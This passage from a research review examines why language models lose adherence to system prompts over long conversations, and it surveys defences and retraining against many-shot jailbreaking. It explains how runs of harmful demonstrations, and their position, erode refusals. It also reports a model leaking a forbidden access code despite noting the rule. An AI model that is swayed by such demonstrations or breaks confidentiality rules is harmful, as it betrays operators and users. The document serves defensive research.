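Split-softmax then scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a prompt share of 40% becomes 63%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%. A tenfold fall in the prompt's share becomes roughly a threefold fall, so split-softmax slows the dilution but doesn't stop it.

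Li and colleagues compared this method with two others on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods can harm the model's other abilities. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each to a strength that lowered the model's score by about 0.5 on MMLU exam questions asked partway through a conversation.

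At that loss in exam performance, guidance helped greatly in the first turn but much less later. Split-softmax worked better than repetition in early turns but worse in late ones. Overall, split-softmax gave the best adherence for a given loss in exam performance, although the comparison used only five system prompts in 20 pairings. Repetition also fills up the context. In a 50-turn conversation with 94 tokens per turn, repeating a 200-token prompt before each user message adds 10,000 tokens to about 4,700 tokens of chat.

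Repetition's late advantage over split-softmax is consistent with dilution. Under split-softmax the prompt's share of attention keeps falling, while repetition keeps adding fresh copies near the question. Repetition leaves all the earlier replies in place, so the model could evidently still follow a nearby rule despite eight turns of them. A much longer run of bad examples can outweigh even a nearby rule, as it did for Llama 3 70B in VerIFY.

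### Where obedience breaks down

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives experimenters a record of whether they noticed the rule. Kariyappa and Suh used these records to sort violations into three kinds:

- **Identification failure:** the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Conflict-resolution failure:** the reasoning mentions the instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
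- **Realisation failure:** the reasoning settles the conflict correctly, but the answer breaks the rule anyway.

An identification failure is closest to a lost instruction, and a conflict-resolution failure is closest to an outweighed one. A realisation failure fits neither well, because the model has identified the rule and resolved the conflict in its favour.

Kariyappa and Suh tested 541 conflicts over format and wording and 1,860 over safety, each with zero, four or eight harmless turns inserted. On format and wording, most of Qwen3.6 35B's failures with no inserted turns were failures to resolve the conflict. As more turns were inserted, a growing share were failures to identify the rule. Gemma 4 31B shifted in the same direction, though it broke the rules much less often.

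The pattern differed in safety conflicts, where Qwen failed mainly at conflict resolution and Gemma rarely failed at any depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed somewhat more often with more turns, mostly at the realisation stage. In one realisation failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and prohibited the model from revealing it. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt, the model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the access code, then included it in the pseudocode.

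The shift towards identification failures is the best evidence in these results that distance can make a model lose track of a rule, but it may overstate the effect. Kariyappa and Suh define a missed conflict as a failure of conflict resolution, but the labelling procedure in their appendix counts it as a failure of identification. In some of these cases, then, the model may have mentioned the rule but not noticed that the user's request would break it. They also caution that written reasoning is not an infallible record of what the network computed. A rule could influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

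### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

Gemma's adherence fell most steeply, from 61.7% with one inserted turn to 0.0% with eight, when the system prompt required English and the user asked for the previous response in French. Kariyappa and Suh ended the same conversations with a system message asking whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. In another version, they let Gemma reply first and then asked whether the reply had broken such an instruction. Gemma answered both questions almost perfectly at every length.

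Every conversation in this test contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would also have scored perfectly. But when Gemma was asked a similar question on the format and wording tasks, it detected 539 of 541 real conflicts and gave one unnecessary warning in 541 harmless conversations, which means it did not report conflicts everywhere.

Dilution could also explain Gemma's answer, because the question changes what the model attends to. During translation, Gemma's attention should go mainly to the source text. A question about higher-priority instructions closely matches the system prompt, so it should raise the prompt's score margin. If 1,800 tokens follow a 200-token prompt, raising the margin from 0 to 4 increases the prompt's attention share from 10% to 86%. The rule may thus have had little effect on the translation, rather than being outweighed by the user's instruction.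 It may have become influential again only when the experimenters asked about it.

Accurate detection rules out the idea that eight turns of added text made the rule inaccessible to the model. It also fits the training-data explanation, which distinguishes retrieving a distant instruction from obeying it.

The size of the decline is hard to explain by dilution in its simplest form. Going from one inserted turn to eight makes the inserted text about eight times as long, so under uniform attention the prompt's share can fall at most about eightfold. Adherence of 61.7% corresponds to odds of about 1.6. If the odds fall in proportion to the prompt's share, they would drop to no less than about 0.2, or 17% adherence. Reaching 0.0% would require another effect as well, such as a threshold below which the rule stops working, or the example set by eight turns in which the assistant did what the user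 asked.

### Warnings that leave out the rule

Kariyappa and Suh also tried adding a fixed warning after the user's message, telling the model to follow the higher-priority instruction if there was a conflict, without repeating that instruction. The warning sharply reduced violations of format and wording rules by Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. To benefit from it, a model still had to find the rule in the distant system prompt, so the rule was available. The warning may have drawn attention to the rule or given more priority to a rule the model had already taken into account. It also came right before the reply, where a single safe demonstration was so effective against many-shot jailbreaks.

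Two more specific checks worked better. In one, a second copy of the model looks for a conflict while the main copy begins its reply. If it finds one, the main copy starts again with a warning that describes the kind of conflict. In the other, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary. Reviewing the draft prevented 81% to 99% of format and wording violations, depending on the model. On harmless requests to Gemma, the conflict check increased the median response time by 17% and the review by 48%.

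The strongest evidence that a rule can be outweighed comes from tests in which another model played the attacker and revised its message up to eight times. The conflict check reduced successful attacks by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3. But in almost all the attacks that still succeeded, the check had detected the conflict. The main copy had received a warning and broke the rule anyway, so a failure to notice the conflict can't explain these cases.

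The warnings deliberately left out secrets and forbidden words, so the model still had to retrieve the exact rule from the system prompt. A defender of the dilution explanation could argue that the model failed at this step. The attacker was also searching for a message that would defeat the rule, whereas an ordinary conversation drifts away from it without anyone trying.

### Storing instructions apart from the history

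*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* describes REA, a system that rebuilds the context before every reply. A small classifier picks out user messages that set a lasting rule, and REA places them at the start of each new context. It compresses each of the model's old replies into eight vectors and leaves out exchanges that have little in common with the current question. The table shows how well Mistral 7B followed rules such as beginning every response with a given letter. A program calculated the scores, which appear to be out of 10.

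| Contents of the context | Adherence score |
|---|---|
| full history | 5.76 |
| old replies compressed | 7.37 |
| selected exchanges, no separate instructions | 1.95 |
| separate instructions, all old replies | 6.63 |
| separate instructions, no old replies | 7.89 |
| separate instructions, selected exchanges | 8.18 |

The score of 1.95 is weaker evidence for separate storage than it appears, because the rule was probably missing from Mistral's context rather than present and ignored. A rule about the first letter has little in common with a question about pottery, so the selection step can leave the rule out. In another test, the experimenters deliberately withheld every true instruction from the separate store and got a similar score, about 2.0.

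The comparison of 6.63 with 7.89 is more useful, because the instructions are stored separately in both cases. Removing the old replies improved adherence, but it removed both tokens and demonstrations. Dilution predicts an improvement because the context is shorter, and the training-data explanation predicts one because the rebuilt context looks more like a short training example. In-context learning also predicts one if the old replies had broken the rule. Some of REA's gain over plain Mistral may also come from its training, since the experimenters trained its compression and reply components on 40,000 conversations of 3 to 15 turns.

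None of the three explanations can account for one published example. At turn 4, REA's context contained the rule to begin with the letter "r" and a request for a fundraising e-mail, with no text from earlier turns. The model still began its reply with "Subject:", as e-mails usually do. At turn 10, it followed the rule again. A task can evidently outweigh a nearby instruction even without a long history, so length doesn't cause every lapse late in a conversation.

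### Contrastive decoding and replaced replies

IHDec, the method that Liu and colleagues developed to enforce the ranking of sources, acts on the model's predictions instead of rebuilding its context. For each new token, it hides each source in turn to compare their influence, and it intervenes if a lower-ranked source has more than a higher-ranked one. When the user's messages have more influence than the system prompt, for example, it computes

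$$\Delta = \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{user hidden}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{system hidden})$$

for every possible token. It rescales these differences and adds them to the model's scores for the next token. Tokens that are likelier without the user's messages gain, and tokens that are likelier without the system prompt lose. The intervention weakens as the reply continues, because otherwise the model tends to wander off topic.

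IHDec raised the adherence of Llama 3.1 8B from 31.2% to 50.7% in multi-turn conflicts and from 15.1% to 52.1% in single-turn conflicts. The method takes about twice as long per token, and it needs access to the model's internal predictions, so developers can't use it on models they reach only through a company's interface. Llama's average score on a ten-point test of general conversation fell slightly, from 9.29 to 9.21.

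The success of IHDec shows that the system prompt can still guide the reply when the user's messages are hidden, but not that it has much influence when they are visible. Hiding the messages removes contrary orders and examples, but it also frees attention for the system prompt, so an instruction could recover whether it had faded or been outweighed.

Plain Llama also showed the opposite of the usual decline, obeying the system prompt about twice as often in multi-turn conflicts as in single-turn ones. However, the comparison isn't a fair test of length, because in some of the multi-turn conversations the user contradicts the system prompt only before the last message, which makes obedience easier.

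Liu and colleagues tested whether distance was responsible by moving the system prompt to the end of the context. In the cases where Llama failed, the user's messages still influenced the reply more than the system prompt did, and the gap was wider in multi-turn conversations. The researchers take this as evidence that position doesn't explain the problem. The finding is hard to explain by distance alone, but the measure is biased towards the user's messages. Hiding them also hides the question, which changes the reply even if the model ignores every contrary order in them.

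Their experiment with replaced replies is more informative. They used a version of Llama trained to distinguish sources by rank, and kept the system prompt and the user's messages in place. Adherence improved when they replaced each earlier assistant reply with a neutral sentence offering to help, and improved further when they used replies GPT-4o had written as if the user had never contradicted the system prompt. Full replies are presumably longer than the neutral sentence, so dilution by length predicts the opposite order. In-context learning predicts the order they found, because the new replies no longer demonstrate obedience to the user's contrary demands.

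## What retraining and scaling results show

Retraining changes the model itself, whereas boosting attention to a rule or replacing old replies changes how an already trained model processes its context. Retraining experiments can therefore show whether post-training can remove the decline or only postpone it. Most of the relevant experiments test refusals rather than system prompts, because many-shot jailbreaking lets experimenters add contrary demonstrations one at a time and observe how a trained behaviour weakens. Their results conflict, and separating how strong a behaviour is in a short context from how fast demonstrations weaken it helps explain why.

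### Level and slope

Let $n$ be the number of demonstrations of an undesired response. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that response is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a high value means the response is unlikely. As demonstrations accumulate, the NLL falls roughly as a power law:

$$\text{NLL} = C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The level $C$ is the NLL after one demonstration, and the slope $\alpha$ sets how fast the NLL falls after that. Suppose a model misbehaves once its NLL drops to a certain value, and 50 demonstrations are enough to get there. If training doubles $C$ and leaves $\alpha$ at 0.5, it takes 200 demonstrations. Lowering the slope has a larger effect. If $\alpha$ drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and $C$ stays the same, it takes 2,500, and if $\alpha$ falls to zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

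In the log-odds model with a term for each explanation, $b$ is the level and $\gamma$ is the slope for demonstrations. The activation steering that Bigelow and colleagues used changes only the level. In the Bayesian account, a lower prior for the undesired behaviour raises the level, and less persuasive demonstrations flatten the slope. Raising the level multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to produce the undesired behaviour under the power law, but only adds a fixed number in the simple Bayesian sum.

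Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that post-training, including fine-tuning aimed at the attack itself, raised the level of the scaling curve but hardly changed its slope. Co-author Rylan Schaeffer says post-training "kept the same scaling laws".

The in-context-learning explanation predicts that training will only delay the failure, because enough demonstrations outweigh even strong prior odds. The training-data explanation can account for this result in ordinary post-training, whose short examples never contained a long run of bad demonstrations. It explains the targeted fine-tuning result less well, because that training included such examples and still only delayed the failure.

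### What ordinary post-training does to the prior

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting their Bayesian law before and after post-training. They fine-tuned their small transformers on text from only one of the five random processes, then tried to restore the other four with demonstrations. Light fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior for those four but left the models' knowledge of each process largely intact, as measured by $P_+$, the probability of the demonstrated kind of text under its own process. Enough demonstrations could therefore revive the suppressed behaviour. Only heavier fine-tuning reduced the knowledge as well.

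Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, changed the probabilities within all five processes, including the one it was supposed to favour. It also distorted the curves so much that every law Arora and colleagues tried fitted them less well. So even in these toy models, the finding that post-training changes only the prior holds for light fine-tuning but not for every method.

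In Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruction training had lowered the prior probability of answering harmful requests and of adopting three unwanted personas. With enough demonstrations, the model still assigned a probability close to 1 to the unwanted behaviour. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies may use too little computation for instruction training, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior.

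Instruction training doesn't always lower the prior. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* finds that base models generally agree with contradictory beliefs in the context at least as often as their instruction-trained versions do, but the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B agreed with such beliefs 18.1% more than its base model.

### Four thousand examples that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got the opposite result from Anthropic. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Arora and colleagues found mainly a lower prior, on about 4,000 examples that each fit in an 8,192-token window. Many of these examples contained 8 to 65 exchanges in which an assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions, followed by one more request and a proper reply. They computed the loss only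 on that last reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations of various lengths and a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

In half of the attack examples, the bad exchanges had made-up speaker labels instead of the model's usual user and assistant markers. The table compares the model's results on tests with made-up labels before and after fine-tuning. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood (NLL), apparently per doubling of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means that adding demonstrations makes the undesired response more likely.

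| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insults (in training) | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| harmful questions, set 1 (in training) | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| harmful questions, set 2 (new) | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| harmful questions, set 3 (new) | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The levels, also in logarithms, barely moved on three of the four sets, while every slope changed. With the usual markers, the slopes after fine-tuning were 0.001, −0.011, 0.010 and 0.002, in the order of the table. Part of the decline remained on the first set of harmful questions, where Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations. That many would take roughly 32,000 tokens, four times the window they used.

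The replies themselves show the difference more plainly. With the usual markers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged what percentage of them were appropriate:

| Demonstrations | Insults, before | Insults, after | Harmful questions (set 1), before | Harmful questions (set 1), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| 4 | 58 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 48 | 4 | 100 | 56 | 98 |

A test without demonstrations would have found the two versions of the model almost identical.

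Some slopes even became positive, which a lower prior can't explain. In Bayesian updating, the prior only sets the starting odds. If additional demonstrations make the undesired behaviour less likely, the factor $r$ by which each one multiplies its odds must have fallen below 1. The model may have learned to treat a run of bad replies as a sign of an attack, so that each further one makes refusal more likely. One pass over 4,000 well-chosen examples was enough to change the slope, which also makes a shortage of computation a less convincing explanation for why it had been hard to change.

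Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the training had simply made the model worse at learning from its context. In their task, the model sees strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a string of the words "odds" and "evens", and has to work out the pattern without instructions. With up to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. The task resembles the number puzzles in the training data, so the result shows that the model kept this kind of in-context learning but is weaker evidence about other kinds. On a test of multi-turn chat, the fine-tuned model scored 7.73 out of 10 and the original scored 7.85, which is not a significant difference. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless questions, but the judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations.

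The result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model. The tests also stopped at 48 demonstrations, about as many as the training examples contained, so the flat slopes are not evidence that the protection extends beyond the trained range.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up speaker labels for their success where Anthropic's fine-tuning had failed, because without the labels the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. If they are right, Anthropic's fine-tuning failed because the bad examples in its data looked too similar, and length had little to do with it.

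### Newer models and the stages of training

Slopes differ widely among models released in 2025 and 2026. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave four open models up to 128 demonstrations and asked each model 1,404 harmful questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, harmful answers generally became more common as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed close to its low starting rate. Dai and Patel suspect, without direct evidence, that OpenAI trained it to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations. Whatever the cause, a nearly flat slope in a released model shows that a steep one isn't inevitable.

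They also mixed in harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant helpfully answers an innocent question, and fitted the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b+1),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a harmful answer, $N_h$ the number of harmful demonstrations and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. For Gemma, $\beta_2$ was −0.20, so 32 harmless exchanges cut the odds of a harmful answer roughly in half. Llama showed a similar effect. Those exchanges made the context longer, which should not have strengthened the refusals if length itself were wearing them down. In-context learning explains the improvement better, because the harmless exchanges demonstrate a well-behaved assistant.

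OLMo's developer published checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless demonstrations changed. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.09, so 32 harmless exchanges raised the odds of a harmful answer by almost 40%. The model had apparently learned from them to comply with requests in general. After DPO, $\beta_2$ was −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, lowered the overall rate of harmful answers but didn't change the slope $\beta_2$. Arora and colleagues' toy models likewise changed more under DPO than under fine-tuning. Dai and Patel don't report the slope for harmful demonstrations at each stage, though that slope matters most for the dispute with Anthropic's finding.

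The effect of demonstrations depends on their position as well as their number. With 32 harmful demonstrations and 32 harmless ones, moving the harmful ones from the beginning to the end raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers by about 35 points. A slope measured with harmful demonstrations right before the question may therefore overstate the effect of the same demonstrations scattered through a conversation.

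### Which kind of example was missing

Ackerman and Panickssery's result partly supports the training-data explanation. Meta's post-training had left Llama 3.1 8B with a steep slope, and training on a few thousand examples of a scarce kind flattened it. But those examples were unusual both in being long and in containing demonstrations that the model had to ignore. The experiment can't show which of these mattered because it had no comparison group trained on short examples of the same kind.

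*When Context Misleads* describes an experiment that varies the second feature at modest lengths. The test presents a false rule with a few worked examples, then asks a factual question. In one case, the user computes force from final velocity instead of the change in velocity, which gives 24 newtons when the correct answer is 8. The resistance score is the percentage of correct answers among answers that match either the facts or the false rule.

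The paper's training method, J-ICL, mixes examples in which the demonstrated rule applies with examples in which it doesn't. For Qwen3 8B, the results were as follows:

| Training | Learning from valid demonstrations | Resistance to misleading ones |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the base model | 69.7 | 27.5 |
| J-ICL without misleading demonstrations | 74.7 | 17.3 |
| full J-ICL | 76.0 | 34.0 |

Both training runs had the same number of updates. Training on valid demonstrations alone made the model more likely to follow misleading ones. When the training also included misleading demonstrations, the model learned better from valid demonstrations and resisted misleading ones more. Resistance also rose in Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, by 12.8 and 22.8 points, but not in Qwen3 4B. A model can therefore learn which demonstrations to follow without seeing very long contexts, although this learning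 is far from complete, since even the best of these scores is well below half.

This favours a narrower claim than the training-data explanation usually makes. Post-training can suppress one kind of in-context learning without affecting the rest. Dai and Patel found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. When every demonstrated reply began with "Answer:", the model copied that opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so it learned the examples' format even while rejecting their content.

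For the French rule, training would then include too few examples in which the assistant has already slipped into English and has to return to French. Training on insults and dangerous questions would probably not teach this, since an ordinary English reply does not look like an attack. Ghost Attention comes closer because it trained the model to follow an instruction in a late reply even though earlier replies may have ignored it.

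Training on longer samples may even create a new problem by increasing the influence of replies that break the system prompt. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on long samples made it favour knowledge from its context, while short samples made it favour knowledge from its weights. A mixture of long and short samples made the model more robust when the two sources conflicted. Because the context contains both the system prompt and the replies that break it, greater reliance on context could strengthen both, and lengthening the training conversations alone might change the balance between them very little.

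### LongSafety and its short control

Huang and colleagues came closest to a direct test of sample length. Their LongSafety dataset has 17,000 samples averaging 40,900 tokens, and every sample ends in a safe response. In some, only the question invites a harmful answer, and in others some or all of the preceding text is harmful. As a control, they made a short version with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts.

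The models were tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts, cut to 32,000 tokens, and scored by how often they picked the safe and relevant answer. The table also shows their scores on a set of short attacks. Each retrained model's training mixture was half one dataset from the table and half LongAlign, a collection of general long-context instructions, so all the retrained models saw some long samples.

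| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B, long test | Llama 3.1 8B, short attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, long test | Qwen2.5 7B, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no retraining | 43.2 | 5.9 | 51.4 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 12.3 | 52.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 2.9 | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety, short version | 50.4 | 13.8 | 59.1 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 33.7 | 63.7 | 35.7 |

On the long test, the short version achieved 64% of the full dataset's gain for Llama and 62% for Qwen. Most of the improvement therefore came from the questions and responses, and the long contexts contributed at most the remaining 4 to 5 points. Changes in the training mixture can shift a score almost as much. When Huang and colleagues trained on LongSafety without LongAlign, Llama's score was 3.9 points lower and Qwen's was 2.8 points higher.

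The comparison with the short version also changes content along with length, as the many-shot experiments did. Deleting the context deletes any harmful material in it, so a model trained on the short version was not trained to respond safely when its context contains such material. That model was also trained on far fewer tokens.

The scores on short attacks are the hardest result to reconcile with the training-data explanation. LongSafety's advantage over its short version was about 20 points on short attacks but 4 to 5 points on long texts. If the dataset worked by filling a gap in training at long lengths, its advantage should have been greatest on long texts. The two tests use different scales, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the full dataset seems to have been better safety training at any length.

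Huang and colleagues also trained six models on LongSafety alone and checked whether the gains carried over to tasks and lengths outside the training data. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | All tasks | Trained tasks | New tasks | All tasks, limit of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 40.6 → 41.1 | 44.9 → 56.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 53.9 → 49.6 | 45.3 → 53.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
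| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 59.0 → 62.2 | 46.4 → 69.4 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 49.2 → 53.4 | 28.4 → 35.7 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 39.0 → 41.0 | 42.2 → 51.3 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 57.8 → 60.3 | 42.2 → 53.7 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

The gains averaged about 12 points on new tasks but only about 1 point on the tasks in the training data. Practice at particular tasks would produce larger gains on those tasks than on new ones. The models may have learned something more general, such as a readiness to choose the cautious option when one is available.

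Training used texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the average gain was the same when the test limit was raised from 32,000 to 128,000. The test texts average only 41,900 tokens, so the higher limit mostly leaves them uncut. The result therefore shows transfer to somewhat longer texts. It provides hardly any evidence about texts four times as long, where strong transfer would contradict the strict view that adherence drops beyond the trained length.

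Huang and colleagues tracked the progress of two models, and both made most of their improvement in the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 samples. That is close to the 4,000 examples in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, and it fits Meta's finding that a tiny share of long examples was enough to preserve long-context ability. If scarce data is the problem, a developer could fix it by adding relatively few examples.

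### Retraining on more turns

LongSafety lengthens the text, mostly without adding turns to the conversation, whereas *TurnWise* adds turns. *TurnWise* continues the post-training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with 10,000 synthetic conversations of two to eight user messages. A judge then compares the model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same question asked alone. If earlier turns did no harm, the conversational reply would win about half the time.

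With fine-tuning, that win rate rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. Against a fixed opponent, GPT-4, the model's win rate rose from 10.0% to 24.1% in conversations, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% on single questions. The gain was therefore mostly in conversations, as the training-data explanation predicts, and performance also declined less from turn to turn. Fine-tuning lowered scores on instruction following and general knowledge by about 5 points each. Adding the conversations to preference training avoided most of this loss but produced a smaller gain.

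These figures measure the quality of chat replies in conversations of at most about 4,700 tokens, and none of the conversations tests whether a system prompt outranks a user. The results are still relevant to the 50-turn tests, which also add turns. Training on a modest number of multi-turn examples removed part of the loss in quality in a 2025 model.

### Model size

Larger models usually learn faster from their context, and Anthropic found that they often need fewer demonstrations before their safety training fails. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a benign version of the same effect in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text. The larger models kept improving from 16 to 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations helped most on examples that conflicted with what the models had learned in training, especially for the models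 with 32 and 235 billion parameters.

*When Context Misleads* found that as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, their ability to learn from valid demonstrations rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while their resistance to misleading ones fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%. Resistance varied far more among leading models, from 13.6% of cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is probably due more to how their developers trained them than to size.

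The pattern has exceptions. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), demonstrations improved the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B on one classification task by 37.3, 35.0 and 14.7 points. The paper concludes that the larger models extracted less from the demonstrations. They may also have had less room to improve because they already did well without them.

Larger models are also better at following instructions in the first place. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave models familiar problems along with an instruction that conflicted with the standard way of answering. On problems they could solve, the smallest models almost always gave the standard answer anyway, while models with 9 and 27 billion parameters mostly followed the instruction.

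Faster learning from context and better adherence can coexist if size raises both the level and the slope. Take two invented models whose log odds of following a rule after $n$ contrary replies are

$$\text{small: } 3 - 0.3\sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{large: } 6 - 0.7\sqrt{n}.$$

After ten such replies, the large model follows the rule 98% of the time and the small one 89%. The rates are about equal after 56 replies, and after 100 they fall to 27% for the large model and 50% for the small one. The large model would rank higher on a benchmark with a single user message but lower on one with a long contrary history.

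Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in post-training as well as in size. McCauley and colleagues found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%, and in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted under conditions in which GPT-4o mini drifted a lot. High compliance in a leading model may reflect years of work on refusals and instruction ranking that no one did for a small open model.

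*TurnWise* reports figures for model families, which let us compare models from the same developer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's reply in a conversation beat its reply to the same question asked alone.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 38.9 (7B) | 34.0 (32B) |
| Qwen 3 | 53.2 (8B) | 48.5 (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.2 (8B) | 36.5 (70B) |

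The larger model lost more in all three families, although its replies were better in absolute terms. One possible reason is that an older version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies in these conversations. Imitating those replies improves a weak model's output but worsens a strong model's. In-context learning would then explain the pattern even if larger models handle length as well as smaller ones. Imitation can't be the only influence, since Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than GPT-4 and still did worse in conversation.

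Attention dilution makes no firm prediction about model size, and internal measurements don't provide one. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how much a system prompt changes the computation inside a model. In Qwen 2.5, this change levels off at about 20% from 14 billion parameters, while in Llama-based models it rises from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion. A larger internal effect also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more obedient or that the effect lasts longer.

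It is unclear whether retraining gets harder with model size. In Arora and colleagues' toy models, the prior shifted more slowly in larger networks, so suppressing a behaviour took more fine-tuning. With J-ICL, however, the improvement in resistance grew with model size, from nothing in Qwen3 4B to 6.4 points at 8B and 12.8 at 14B. The toy models learned only to favour one process over others, whereas J-ICL teaches a model to judge whether a demonstrated rule applies, which a larger model may learn more easily.
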